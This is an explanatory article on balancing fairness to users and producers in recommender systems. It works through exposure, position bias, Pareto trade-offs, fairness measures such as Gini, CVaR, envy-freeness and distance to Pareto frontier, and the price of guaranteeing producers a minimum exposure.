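# Balancing fairness to users and producers in recommender systems with multi-objective gradient methods

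## What do users and producers each want from a recommender system?

A recommender system is software that takes a catalogue too large to browse and chooses the few items each person sees, such as the songs in a playlist, the films on a home screen or the listings on a shop's front page. Most learn from behaviour. Spotify, for example, infers a "taste profile" from what each listener searches for, plays, skips and saves, and uses it to select and order content across the app. For a long time researchers judged recommenders almost entirely by whether users liked the results. But on a marketplace or media platform, each item also has a maker or seller whose income depends on whether the system shows it.

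Researchers studying two-sided fairness try to build recommenders that serve both users and producers. One approach is to train the model on several objectives at once, such as accuracy, fairness to users and exposure for producers. Each objective has its own gradient, the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters improves that objective fastest, and the training method must combine these gradients into a single step.

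### From a score to somebody's attention

A trained model first gives each user-item pair a relevance score, which estimates how much the user wants the item. A ranking step then uses these scores to produce an ordered list. When the user looks at the list, how much attention each item gets depends on people's viewing habits.

*Beyond Personalization* (Abdollahpouri, Adomavicius and colleagues, 2019) defines a recommender system as a function that takes a user, an item and the record of past interactions (ratings, clicks, purchases) and returns a number for ranking. In a system built only for users, that number predicts how much the user will like the item, so an item the user likes better should never score below one the user likes less. This requirement no longer applies when the system also considers other parties. A platform may rank a newcomer's song above one the listener would slightly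 prefer, in which case the score only determines the order of the list and does not predict taste.

*Equity by Design?* (Seputis, Timans and Verma, 2026) instead leaves the relevance scores unchanged, as forecasts of users' taste, and handles everyone else's interests in a separate allocation stage. This stage decides which items fill which users' slots, and it doesn't have to follow the order of the scores.

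### The three parties

Companies were mixing interests other than the user's into their recommendations well before academics named the practice, often through separate "business rules" that promoted profitable or discounted stock. *De-centering the (Traditional) User* (Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues, 2025) dates the term "multistakeholder recommendation" to 2017. Burke's *Multisided Fairness for Recommendation* applied the idea to fairness that same year. It divides the parties into consumers (users), providers (producers) and the system (the platform), and notes that a platform may owe fairness to users, producers or both. A job board owes it to both. Men and women with similar qualifications should see jobs with similar salaries, and vacancies at minority-owned firms should reach strong candidates as often as other firms' vacancies do.

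Users want relevance. For a hypothetical music service, Burke and colleagues list the listener's goals as enjoyment, wellbeing and personal development, and suggest possible measures such as ratings, reviews and sharing. It is harder to tell whether users also want fairness for producers. In the interviews for *Fairness and Transparency in Recommendation* (2021), very few participants had ever thought about it. After a short discussion, many called it important, though most remained unsure how it would affect their own recommendations. This is weak evidence that they would accept worse recommendations, since calling fairness important in an interview didn't require them to give anything up.

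Producers want people to find their work and then play or buy it. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) notes that researchers usually use exposure to represent these benefits, and suggests that in music, artists who suit a listener's taste equally well should get comparable exposure. Exposure is only a stand-in for income, because a song that listeners see and skip earns little, but it is the benefit that the platform controls most directly. Exposure also compounds over time. *The Order of Recommendation Matters* (2025) cites empirical and theoretical work in which social influence and the recommender itself amplify early, random differences in popularity.

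The platform wants revenue, so it needs both users and producers to stay. Burke observes that a job seeker who gets poor suggestions may move to a competitor, and so may an employer whose vacancies never reach good candidates. But the platform is not neutral. Spotify says that it puts listener satisfaction first, but that commercial considerations, such as the cost of a piece of content, may influence recommendations. Under its Discovery Mode, an artist or label marks a song as a priority, the song becomes more likely to appear in personalised sessions, and Spotify takes a commission on the resulting streams.

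*Dance to My Tune!* (Gambato and Sandrini, 2025) models this arrangement with one platform and two competing labels. In the model, the platform always has an incentive to promote whichever music is cheapest for it to stream. Listeners respond by choosing more of their music by hand, which takes effort, and the market as a whole becomes less efficient. The favoured label can also lose when it accepts the discount only to stop its rival from doing so. These results are theoretical and don't measure Spotify's behaviour, but they give a reason to treat the platform's interest separately from the producers', even where both seem to want the same song promoted.

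### Two songs and two slots

People tend to read a list from the top, and many never reach the bottom, so an item gets more looks in the first slot than it would in the fifth. This effect is called position bias. Researchers quantify it by giving each position a weight. *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018) uses 1/log(1 + *j*) for position *j*. With base-2 logarithms, the weights are 1 for the top slot, 0.63 for the second and 0.50 for the third.

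Suppose a model is ranking two songs by different artists in a two-slot list, and it scores song A at 0.80 and song B at 0.78 for a certain listener. Sorting by score always puts A first, so A gets an exposure of 1 and B gets 0.63, which are 61% and 39% of the total. If the scores are accurate, A has 51% of the combined merit and B has 49%.

Singh and Joachims make the same point with six job applicants. Three men have relevance 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and three women have 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75, so sorting by relevance places every man above every woman. The groups' average relevance differs by 0.03, but Singh and Joachims report a 30% shortfall in exposure for the women. That figure seems to be the difference between the groups' average exposure weights, which are 0.71 for the men and 0.39 for the women. Relative to the men, the women get 45% less exposure.

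A fixed order cannot repair this. Even if two items are exactly equal in relevance, one of them has to come second, and if the order never changes it comes second every time. Diaz, Mitra and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure*, therefore argue for what they call a stochastic ranking policy. This randomised ranking policy is a rule that draws each ranking from a probability distribution instead of always showing the same order. An item's exposure is then an average over the rankings that the policy might draw:

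$$\text{exposure}(d) = \sum_{r} \pi(r)\, v(\text{position of } d \text{ in } r)$$

Here π(*r*) is the probability of ranking *r*, and *v* is the position weight.

For the two songs, let *p* be the probability that A goes on top. A's exposure is then *p* + 0.63(1 − *p*), or 0.63 + 0.37*p*. If exposure is proportional to relevance, A should get 0.80/(0.80 + 0.78), or 50.6%, of the total exposure of 1.63, which is 0.825. Solving for *p* gives about 0.53, so the platform shows A first 53% of the time and B first 47%.

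The listener loses very little. A list's discounted relevance is the sum of each song's relevance times the weight of its slot. This is 0.80 + 0.63 × 0.78 = 1.2914 with A on top, and 1.2840 with B on top. Each swap therefore lowers discounted relevance by 0.0074, which is the gap in relevance (0.02) times the gap in position weight (0.37). Swapping 47% of the time lowers it by an average of 0.0035, or about 0.3%.

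Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) is the standard way to report such a figure. It divides a list's discounted relevance by the highest value any order could reach, so a perfect ranking scores 1. Here the sorted list scores 1 and the proportional policy averages 0.997. Some versions replace relevance with 2^relevance − 1. This example treats the model's scores as the truth, whereas in real evaluations researchers compute NDCG from what users turned out to like.

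Fairness reduces relevance so little here because the two songs' scores are so close. If B had scored 0.40, each swap would lose 14% of discounted relevance. There would also be no reason to swap, because A would merit 67% of the exposure and would get only 61% even if it were always ranked first. Across a whole platform, the sums include all users, and a producer's exposure is the total for that producer's items. *Joint Multisided Exposure Fairness for Recommendation* (2022) arranges these quantities in a matrix with a row for each user and a column for each item. At that scale, a platform can achieve part of this fairness without randomizing, by ranking A first for some listeners and B first for others.

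Both inputs to the calculation are less reliable than they look, starting with the position weights. *Following the Eye-Tracking Evidence* (Kang, de Rijke and Oosterhuis, 2026) reanalysed recordings of 87 people choosing films on a Netflix-style screen with ten rows that scroll sideways. Over 2,375 screens, people looked at the top-left film 91% of the time. They looked at the next four films in the top row 79%, 80%, 82% and 84% of the time, so from the second film on, attention rose towards the right-hand edge. The logarithmic formula, applied along that row, would give the fifth film only 39% of the first film's attention. After people swiped to the next page, their attention ran from right to left. These results come from one layout and one browsing task, so they aren't enough to derive a replacement formula, but anyone who uses the textbook weights to audit exposure on such a screen could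 badly misjudge the size of the inequality.

The second is relevance. Sharing exposure in proportion to relevance treats the score as a measure of what an item deserves, but *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking* (2023) argues that this idea of "worthiness" remains undefined. A difference of 0.02 between two estimates may also be nothing but model error, in which case sorting gives A the larger share of exposure because of that error.

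### Comparing policies when there are two objectives

Zheng warned in *Multi-Stakeholder Recommendation* (2017) that raising one party's utility may lower another's, and Jannach, in *Multi-Objective Recommender Systems* (2022), counts conflict between stakeholders as one of five kinds of competing goals in recommendation. A platform therefore needs a way to compare policies that differ on two measures, as the table does for the two songs. The exposure gap is the difference, in percentage points, between song A's share of exposure and the 50.6% its relevance warrants, so a smaller gap is fairer.

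| How often A goes on top | NDCG | A's share of exposure | Exposure gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 1.0000 | 61.3% | 10.7 |
| 75% of the time | 0.9986 | 55.7% | 5.0 |
| 53% of the time | 0.9973 | 50.6% | 0 |
| 25% of the time | 0.9957 | 44.3% | 6.3 |

One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The 75% policy dominates the 25% policy because it has a higher NDCG and a smaller gap. Plain sorting does not dominate the 25% policy, because its gap is larger. A policy is Pareto optimal if no available policy dominates it, and the Pareto front is the set of outcomes of all Pareto optimal policies. The outcomes in the first three rows of the table lie on the front, as do those of every other policy that puts A on top between 53% and 100% of the time. Pareto optimality rules out dominated policies but does not determine which of the remaining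 policies to choose. The idea comes from economics, where Francis Edgeworth described it in 1881 and Vilfredo Pareto defined it formally in 1906 (Zheng and Wang, 2021, *Multi-Objective Recommendations*).

The simplest way to choose a policy is to turn each objective into a loss, multiply each loss by a positive weight, and find the policy with the smallest total. Zheng and Wang note that with positive weights the result is always Pareto optimal. In the two-song example, however, changing the weights often doesn't change the policy. Moving from plain sorting to the proportional policy lowers NDCG by 0.0027 and the exposure gap by 0.107 (writing percentage points as fractions), which is about forty times as much. If the two weights add up to 1, any fairness weight above roughly 2.5% leads to the proportional policy, and any weight below that leads to plain sorting. No weight makes the 75% policy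 the unique best choice, although it is Pareto optimal too. A team that tried fairness weights of 10%, 50% and 90% would get the proportional policy each time and might conclude that there was no trade-off.

This happens because the front in the example is a straight line. When losses are being minimised, different weights lead to different compromises on a convex front. *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) explains that on a concave front the weighted sum finds only the two ends. It also describes Tchebycheff scalarisation, which minimises the largest weighted loss instead of the total. This method can reach every part of the front, but the maximum has kinks that slow down gradient training. Another option is to optimise one objective and put a limit on the other. Maximising NDCG with the gap limited to about 5 points gives the 75% policy directly.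 An exposure floor, which guarantees each producer a minimum exposure, is a limit of this sort.

### Three places to intervene

With two songs, there is only one number to choose. A real platform has a model with many parameters and a new list to fill at every visit, and it can intervene at three points. It can re-rank, changing the order or choice of items after scoring without changing the trained model. It can add fairness losses to training so that the model learns scores that reflect several objectives. Gradient methods are used at this point, and many of them adjust the weights on the objectives during training and aim for a point where no small step improves every objective. Finally, the platform can train through the allocation step so that the model learns to avoid the scoring errors that lead to bad allocations.

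Re-ranking has attracted much of the attention because it works with any underlying model and has performed strongly on fairness, according to *The Unfairness of Multifactorial Bias in Recommendation* (2026). It is also easier to revise when a platform changes its definition of fairness. A method that builds fairness into the training objective requires retraining the model, as *When Is a Cheap Fairness Edit Safe?* (2026) points out, while a re-ranker needs only a new rule.

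## How is fairness to each side measured?

Wherever a platform intervenes, it first has to express fairness as a number. User-side measures usually describe how evenly the system distributes good recommendations, while producer-side measures usually describe how it distributes exposure. Researchers can compare single users or producers (individual fairness) or the averages of groups such as age bands or genres (group fairness). Rampisela (2025), in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, studied more than 29 of these measures and found that some rank the same recommenders in conflicting orders.

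### Users and the quality of their lists

Researchers usually score each user's list, often with NDCG, and then compare the average scores of two groups, A and B:

$$\text{gap} = \left|\,\overline{\text{NDCG}}_A - \overline{\text{NDCG}}_B\,\right|$$

*A Survey on Multisided Fairness in Recommender Systems* (Shafiloo, Stratigi and Stefanidis) lists typical comparisons between groups of users, such as active and inactive users, or people with mainstream tastes and everyone else. Active users often get better recommendations because the model has more of their behaviour to learn from. Multi-FR, a gradient method with four fairness losses, trains the model to reduce this kind of gap.

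A small gap between groups isn't always good, because a platform can close it by giving the better-served group worse recommendations, which helps nobody. Averages can also hide large differences inside each group. Rampisela gives a hand-picked example with one group of 11 users, whose average NDCG was 0.546, and another of 901 users, whose average was 0.471. The Gini index measures inequality and equals 0 when everyone has the same amount. It is 0.037 for the two group averages, which is close to perfect equality, but 0.446 for the 912 individual users. Rampisela found the same masking effect across eight recommenders and three datasets, however the users were grouped. Another measure in Rampisela's thesis averages the difference in NDCG over pairs of users and gives more weight to similar pairs, so it is largest when similar users get lists of very different quality.

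An alternative is to look only at the worst-off user. Dividing each user's utility by the highest utility that any list could give that user puts everyone on the same scale, and the measure is the lowest of these ratios:

$$\min_{u}\ \frac{\text{utility}(u)}{\text{best possible utility}(u)}$$

If a user's ideal list has a total relevance of 2.0 and the actual list has 1.6, the ratio is 0.8. Making other users' lists worse can't raise the minimum ratio across users. But the minimum is often useless when researchers judge lists against what users actually clicked or played, because some users get no relevant items. Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of Pareto-based Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance*, tested sixteen systems on Last.fm listening data. Even the best system gave 21% of users a ten-item list with nothing relevant in it, so the minimum NDCG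 was 0 for all sixteen. Using predicted relevance scores avoids this problem, but the measure is then only as reliable as the predictions.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), which comes from finance, is a compromise between the average and the worst case. It is the average loss of the worst-off fraction β of groups. If $L_g$ is the loss of group *g* (for example, 1 minus its average NDCG) and there are *G* groups, then

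$$\text{CVaR}_\beta = \frac{1}{\beta G}\sum_{g\,\in\,\text{worst } \beta G} L_g = \min_t\left[\,t + \frac{1}{\beta G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\max(L_g - t,\,0)\right]$$

whenever β*G* is a whole number. Suppose that five groups have losses of 0.70, 0.60, 0.50, 0.45 and 0.40. The worst 40% are the first two, so CVaR is 0.65. With β at 100% it is the ordinary average, 0.53, and with β at 20% it is the worst group's loss, 0.70. The second form of the formula gives the same answer without sorting the groups, which is convenient for gradient training.

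Envy-freeness instead tests whether any user would prefer another user's list. In a system built only for users, nobody would, at least according to the model's scores, because each user already gets their highest-scoring items. Envy appears when the platform has to put less relevant items in some users' lists to give the producers of those items exposure. It also appears when items run out, as with event tickets, hotel rooms and medical appointments, which Shafiloo and colleagues discuss.

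If two fans want the last ticket, no allocation can remove all envy. Envy-freeness up to one item is a weaker requirement. For every pair of users *u* and *v*, there must be some item *i* in *v*'s list whose removal would end *u*'s envy:

$$V_u(R_u) \ \ge\ V_u(R_v \setminus \{i\}) \quad \text{for some } i \in R_v$$

Here $R_u$ is *u*'s list and $V_u$ is the total relevance of a list to *u*. Suppose the two items on Ana's list have relevance 0.5 and 0.4 to her, while the two on Ben's list would have relevance 0.8 and 0.6 to her. She would prefer his list, by 1.4 to 0.9. Without its best item, his list would be worth only 0.6 to her, so she passes the test. Removing one item loosens the test more for a list of two than for a list of twenty.

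### Producers and their share of exposure

Let $e_p$ be producer *p*'s share of all exposure and $m_p$ its share of merit, for example the relevance of its items summed over all users. With *n* producers, equal exposure means $e_p = 1/n$ for each. Exposure proportional to merit means $e_p = m_p$, so every producer gets the same exposure per unit of merit.

Real allocations rarely match either rule, so researchers measure the deviation. One option is the squared distance *D* from a target share $t_p$. Another is the Gini index, which compares producers with each other after sorting their shares from smallest, $e_{(1)}$, to largest, $e_{(n)}$:

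$$D = \sum_{p}(e_p - t_p)^2 \qquad\qquad \text{Gini} = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{n}(2j-n-1)\,e_{(j)}}{n\sum_{j=1}^{n} e_{(j)}}$$

Suppose producers A, B, C and D get 60%, 25%, 10% and 5% of the exposure, and their merit shares are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The differences from merit are 0.20, −0.05, −0.10 and −0.05, and their squares add up to 0.055. The Gini index weights the sorted shares by −3, −1, 1 and 3, which gives (−0.15 − 0.10 + 0.25 + 1.80)/4 = 0.45. The table compares this allocation with three others.

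| Allocation (A / B / C / D) | Gini index | Squared distance from merit | Smallest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current: 60 / 25 / 10 / 5 | 0.45 | 0.055 | 5% |
| Proportional to merit: 40 / 30 / 20 / 10 | 0.25 | 0 | 10% |
| Equal: 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 | 0 | 0.050 | 25% |
| Current shares reversed: 5 / 10 / 25 / 60 | 0.45 | 0.415 | 5% |

An allocation proportional to merit still has a Gini index of 0.25, so a team that lowers the index to 0 will end up with an allocation that doesn't match merit. Equal exposure, which has an index of 0, is almost as far from merit as the current allocation. In the last row, the least deserving producer gets 60% of the exposure, but the Gini index is unchanged because it depends only on the sizes of the shares and not on who gets them.

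A minimum-exposure rule requires every producer's share of exposure $e_p$ to be at least a floor $\varepsilon$. Researchers can report the smallest share, as the table does, or the fraction of producers that reach the floor. With a floor of 25%, half the producers reach it under both the current and the merit-based allocations, although the two allocations differ on every other measure.

All of these measures count only exposure. A revenue measure also includes the chance of a sale and the price:

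$$\text{revenue}(p) = \sum_{i \in p}\ \sum_{u}\ \text{exposure}(u,i)\times P(\text{buy}\mid\text{seen})\times \text{price}(i)$$

If A sells items for €5 and D sells items for €60, and viewers are equally likely to buy either, then A's 60% of exposure and D's 5% bring in the same revenue. Researchers can apply the Gini index or a floor to each producer's revenue instead of its exposure. Shafiloo and colleagues list revenue among the platform's measures, where it usually means total revenue, which can rise even while most producers earn less.

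### Which users see which items

Producer measures that add up exposure over all users can miss discrimination between users. *Joint Multisided Exposure Fairness for Recommendation* deals with this by comparing actual and target exposure in blocks, each made up of one group of users and one group of items. Let $E_{ui}$ be the probability that user *u* sees item *i*, and let $T_{ui}$ be the target, which in this framework is equal for all items that are equally relevant to *u*. The measure is then

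$$\text{GG-F} = \frac{1}{N_{\text{blocks}}}\sum_{(U,\,D)}\Big(\text{average of } (E_{ui}-T_{ui}) \text{ over } u \in U,\ i \in D\Big)^2$$

The measure averages deviations in exposure within a block before squaring, so too much exposure for one item can cancel out too little for another. Only consistent overexposure or underexposure of an item group to a user group counts. Changing the groups gives the other five measures in the family. If every user and every item forms its own group, no deviations cancel and the measure captures individual fairness. If all users form a single group, it measures only fairness to producers.

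The paper illustrates this with four job seekers, two men and two women, and four jobs, of which two pay well and two badly. Every job suits every candidate, and the system shows one job at a time, so each candidate should see each job a quarter of the time. Suppose instead that each candidate sees only two of the jobs, each half the time. The formulas then give these distances:

| What the candidates see | Each candidate, each job | Gender by pay level | All candidates, each job |
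|---|---|---|---|
| One well-paid and one badly paid job each, with all four jobs shown equally often to each gender | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 |
| Men see the well-paid jobs, women the badly paid ones | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0 |
| Everyone sees only the well-paid jobs | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |

In the second row, women never see the well-paid jobs. Neither a producer measure nor an NDCG gap would detect this, because every employer gets the right total exposure and each candidate's list contains only relevant jobs.

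The choice of measure also changes how real recommenders compare. The paper tested 15 recommenders at seven levels of randomness on MovieLens 1M, a set of film ratings from about 6,000 people. Individual fairness correlated only weakly with the other five measures. The paper also scored five of the recommenders on how well they traded relevance against disparity as their rankings became more random. One of them, SLIM, scored best on individual fairness and worst on four of the other measures.

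### Problems with common measures

The table below shows five item-side measures for one set of recommendations. Rampisela generated the recommendations by running MultiVAE, a neural recommender, on Last.fm data with 1,859 users and 2,823 items. In the formulas, *e* is an item's share of all recommendation slots and *n* is the number of items.

| Measure | What it computes | Score | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
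| Coverage | Share of items that appear in at least one list | 0.68 | Doesn't depend on how often an item appears |
| Entropy | $-\sum e \log_n e$, rescaled | 0.76 | Undefined if any item never appears |
| Jain's index | $1/(n\sum e^2)$ | 0.13 | Can't reach 0, and often can't reach 1 |
| Satisfied items | Share of items that appear at least (slots ÷ items, rounded down) times | 0.23 | Always 1 when there are fewer slots than items |
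| Gini index (lower is fairer) | As above | 0.78 | Often can't reach 0 or 1 |

All five nominally run from 0 to 1, but the system looks fairly even if judged only by entropy, while a few items seem to take almost everything if it is judged only by Jain's index.

Some of the flaws are easy to fix. Entropy can't be computed when an item never appears, because the logarithm of 0 is undefined. This happened with every recommender in the Last.fm test. Rampisela's correction leaves those items out. The problem with "satisfied items" has no such fix. If a platform has more items than slots, the required number of appearances rounds down to 0, so every item counts as "satisfied", even if nobody sees it.

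The limits of the Gini index need more care. When a system recommends *k* different items to each user, the most unequal outcome is for everyone to get the same *k*, which gives a Gini index of 1 − *k*/*n* instead of 1. For ten-item lists, that is 0.90 with a catalogue of 100 items and 0.996 with the Last.fm catalogue, so this limit matters mainly for small catalogues. The lower limit can cause more trouble. With 1,000 users, ten slots each and 50,000 items, at least 40,000 items must go unseen. Even a system that never recommends the same item twice has a Gini index of 0.80, and it would look very unfair to anyone who didn't know the limit. Rampisela therefore rescales the index so that the fairest achievable outcome is 0 and the least fair is 1:

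$$\text{Gini}' = \frac{\text{Gini} - \text{Gini}_{\min}}{\text{Gini}_{\max} - \text{Gini}_{\min}}$$

With the four producers, the highest possible value is 0.75, when one of them gets everything. Their index of 0.45 becomes 0.60 after rescaling.

Measures that compare exposure with relevance can have the opposite problem and make every system look fair. One of them, inequity of amortized attention, averages the gap between each item's exposure and its relevance. All sixteen systems in the 2026 Last.fm tests scored 0.004 on it, where 0 is perfect, although their Gini indices ranged from 0.70 to 0.91. This is largely because each user sees ten items out of thousands and likes only a few, so most of the gaps in the average are close to 0. Rampisela's rescaled versions spread such scores out.

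### Scoring fairness and relevance together

In the 2026 tests on six datasets, the system with the most relevant recommendations was never the fairest. Researchers have designed single measures to capture both relevance and fairness. For example, "item better-off" counts the items whose benefit from exposure is at least 10% higher than under a random ranking, and "mean max envy" measures how much an item would gain from swapping exposure with another. But 73% of the time, the system that scored best on these joint measures was also the best on relevance alone or fairness alone.

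Rampisela, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance in Recommender Systems with Pareto Frontier*, propose measuring how far a system is from the best trade-off that the data allow. The method, called distance to Pareto frontier (DPFR), builds a Pareto front from the test data, meaning the interactions that researchers hide from the model during training:

1. Give every user as many truly relevant items as possible. Where there is a choice, use the items with the least exposure so far.
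2. Replace one appearance of the most frequently recommended item with an item that nobody has seen yet or, if there are none left, with the least recommended one. Start with users who have the popular item at the bottom of their lists, where removing it does the least harm.
3. Record the relevance and fairness scores, and repeat until the items appear as evenly as possible. The recorded pairs of scores form the front.
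4. Choose a reference point on the front. A weight α from 0 to 1 sets how far along it lies, starting from the most relevant end, so α = 0.5 is the midpoint.

A system with relevance *r* and fairness *f* then has the following distance from the reference point (*r*\*, *f*\*), and a smaller distance is better:

$$\text{DPFR} = \sqrt{(r^* - r)^2 + (f^* - f)^2}$$

In the paper's illustration, model A is the fairest, model B gives the most relevant recommendations, and model C does reasonably well on both. A ranks first on the plain average of the two scores (0.55, against 0.50 for C), but C ranks first on distance, where lower is better (0.376, against 0.582 for A).

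The 2026 paper by Rampisela and colleagues tests how robust this method is, first by checking whether the computed front matches the true one. Checking every possibility is impractical at full scale, since there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten items out of 100 for a single user. The paper therefore used 100 small samples from each dataset, each with two to five users and four or five items. On every dataset, at least 93% of the computed fronts matched the true front exactly, and on three of the six datasets, all of them did. This is good evidence that the procedure works on tiny problems, but errors could build up over the thousands of replacements that a full dataset needs.

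The paper then compared the method with plain averaging, using twelve pairs of relevance and fairness measures on each dataset. The top-ranked recommender differed between the two methods in 29% of cases with real recommenders, and in 74% of cases with artificial ones, whose relevance the researchers lowered in steps. The paper concludes that averaging is unreliable because fairness scores usually vary more between systems than relevance scores do, and so dominate the average.

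These figures show that DPFR and averaging differ, not that averaging is wrong. In the paper's tests, Manhattan distance, which adds the two shortfalls without squaring them, gave exactly the same rankings as averaging. DPFR therefore differs from the average mostly because it squares the shortfalls, which makes one large shortfall count for more than two moderate ones with the same sum. For example, shortfalls of 0.6 and 0 give a distance of 0.60, while 0.3 and 0.3 give 0.42. This preference for balance is reasonable, but a team that doesn't share it has little reason to give up the average.

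The weight α also has less effect than its definition suggests. According to the 2025 paper, only relevance counts when α is 0, but the later tests show that fairness still affects the ranking there. On three of the datasets, changing α made almost no difference. The 2026 paper suggests choosing the α at which the relevance and fairness measures agree about equally well with the combined ranking. Where such a value existed, it was most often between 0.3 and 0.4. Computing the full front took up to 14 hours on the largest test set, but on most datasets 6 or 12 points gave nearly the same ranking much faster.

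DPFR measures fairness only in how exposure is divided among items. It averages relevance over all users, so a system can score well while giving one group of users poor recommendations.

### What is a fair share?

Choosing a measure also means choosing a view of what producers are owed. Equal exposure is the simplest view and requires no estimate of merit, but it can waste users' attention. In Rampisela's example, a film service shows niche films to a general audience, which evens out exposure but leaves viewers less satisfied. The result also depends on whether exposure is divided equally among producers or among items. Dividing it among producers gives a singer with one song as much exposure as a label with a thousand, while dividing it among items gives the label a thousand times as much. Shafiloo and colleagues add that a producer can have enough exposure in total while the system shows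 only a few of its popular items.

Sharing exposure by merit avoids much of this waste, and it matches the common intuition that two applicants with similar qualifications should be similarly visible to recruiters. The main objection is that platforms estimate merit from clicks, which depend on earlier exposure. Suppose 20% of the listeners who notice either of two songs will play it. Song A is in the top slot, where all 1,000 listeners notice it, and song B is in the second, where 630 do. A gets 200 plays and B gets 126. If the platform treats plays as merit, A deserves 61% of the exposure, which is what the top slot already gives it. The squared distance from merit is 0, so the ranking looks perfectly fair, even though listeners like the two songs equally.

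Dividing each song's plays by the number of people who noticed it would correct the estimate, since both songs would then score 0.20. But this requires knowing how many people noticed each song, and eye-tracking results from Kang and colleagues show that the textbook position weights can be badly wrong. The correction also can't help an item that nobody has ever seen. Randomised rankings can help by placing less popular items where people will notice them, and *Joint Multisided Exposure Fairness for Recommendation* cites several studies that use randomisation to collect less biased feedback. Without such measures, the bias can grow. Shafiloo and colleagues explain that popular items generate more data, so models estimate their relevance more accurately, which makes them even more visible.

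User-side measures have a similar weakness. An item that a user never rated or clicked normally counts as irrelevant in test data, so part of an NDCG gap may only reflect how well the data cover each user's tastes. The goal of equal quality for all users is also open to dispute. Rampisela cites an argument by Deldjoo and colleagues that paying users should get better recommendations than free users.

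A guaranteed minimum requires less agreement. The platform promises every producer a certain share and allocates the rest by relevance, so it doesn't need a precise estimate of anyone's merit. With the four producers, a floor of 10% moves five points of exposure from A to D. The Gini index falls from 0.45 to 0.375 and the squared distance from merit falls from 0.055 to 0.035, so someone who favours equality and someone who favours merit could both support the change. If A gives up enough for everyone to have at least 20%, the shares become 35%, 25%, 20% and 20%, the Gini index falls to 0.125, and the squared distance falls to 0.015.

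Raising the floor above that level makes the shares more equal but moves them further from merit. A floor of 25% makes all shares equal, which reduces the Gini index to 0 but more than triples the distance from merit, to 0.050. Where to set the floor is therefore a judgement, which may also depend on what producers say they want and how much relevance users lose.

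## How much do users lose when producers are guaranteed exposure?

Without a guaranteed minimum, many producers get almost no exposure. Greenwood, Chiniah and Garg (2024), in *User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations*, built a test recommender for arXiv, a website where researchers post their papers. When it gave each reader their best match, on average more than 47% of the papers had less than a 0.0001% chance of reaching any reader, even with as many readers as papers.

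To give those papers an audience, a platform has to show some readers a paper that suits them less. The price of fairness expresses the loss as a share of what people had before:

$$\text{price of fairness} = \frac{\text{utility without the guarantee} - \text{utility with it}}{\text{utility without the guarantee}}$$

Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis defined the price of fairness in 2011 for optimisation problems in general. In recommendation, researchers have applied it to the worst-off user, the average user and the platform's revenue, and the results differ a good deal.

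### A model with one recommendation per user

Greenwood, Chiniah and Garg use the worst-off user. In their model, the platform shows each user one item, and each item stands for a producer. Let $w_{ij}$ be the relevance of item *j* to user *i*, and let $\rho_{ij}$ be the probability that the platform shows *j* to *i*. Both sides gain $w_{ij}$ from a recommendation, since an author also benefits more from a reader who is interested in the paper. The model then puts each side's utility on a scale from 0 to 1:

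$$U_i = \frac{\sum_j \rho_{ij} w_{ij}}{\max_j w_{ij}} \qquad\qquad I_j = \frac{\sum_i \rho_{ij} w_{ij}}{\sum_i w_{ij}}$$

Each item's utility is scaled to equal 1 when the platform shows the item to every user. Without this scaling, an item that nobody likes much would need a huge audience to reach the same utility as other items.

The platform maximises the utility of the worst-off user, subject to a guarantee for the worst-off item:

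$$\max_{\rho}\ \min_i U_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \min_j I_j \ \ge\ \gamma\, I^*_{\min}$$

Here $I^*_{\min}$ is the highest minimum item utility any policy could achieve, and γ sets the strength of the guarantee, from 0 (none) to 1 (the strongest possible). When γ is 0, all users get their favourite item, so even the worst-off user has a utility of 1. The price of fairness is therefore 1 minus the worst-off user's utility when γ is 1.

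### Why the price depends on how much tastes differ

Greenwood and colleagues explain the main idea with two items. Suppose half the users value song 1 at 0.9 and song 2 at 0.1, and the other half have the opposite tastes. If the platform plays everyone their favourite, each song reaches 0.9 on its own scale, which is the highest minimum possible. In this case, the platform can give producers the strongest guarantee without any loss to users.

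Now suppose that everyone values song 1 at 0.9 and song 2 at 0.1. Each song's utility is then the share of users who hear it, so the strongest guarantee gives each song half the audience. A user who hears the better song half the time has a utility of (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1)/0.9, or 0.56, so the price of fairness is 44%. A guarantee half as strong (γ = 0.5) requires song 2 to reach a quarter of the audience and lowers utility by 22%, so the loss grows in proportion to γ.

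Users lose a lot only if they agree about the items and also like some of them much more than others. When all users agree, the fraction they lose under the strongest guarantee is 1 minus the ratio of the items' average relevance to the highest relevance. The loss is under 6% for two songs with relevance 0.9 and 0.8, but 80% for one song at 0.9 and nine at 0.1.

The platform can also distribute the same total loss differently. In the 44% example, it could always play song 1 to half the users and song 2 to the other half. The songs would do just as well and the average loss would still be 44%, but half the users would lose nothing and the rest would lose 89%. Maximising the worst-off user's utility rules this out. Jon Kleinberg and Michela Meister studied how widely such losses can spread. Greenwood and colleagues, who cite the work as private correspondence from 2024, say it relates the size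 of a loss under the strongest guarantee to the proportion of users who suffer it in the worst case. Their result would therefore limit how many users can lose a given amount, whereas the price of fairness concerns only the worst-off user.

Most populations are neither evenly split nor unanimous. Theorem 3 in Greenwood and colleagues' paper covers the cases in between, for any number of items and two types of user with exactly opposite preferences. The price of fairness is lowest when the two types are equally common and rises steadily as either one comes to dominate. For the two songs, the model gives these figures:

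| Users who prefer song 1 | Their utility | Everyone else's utility | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 25% | 1 | 0.84 | 16% |
| 10% | 1 | 0.71 | 29% |
| None | – | 0.56 | 44% |

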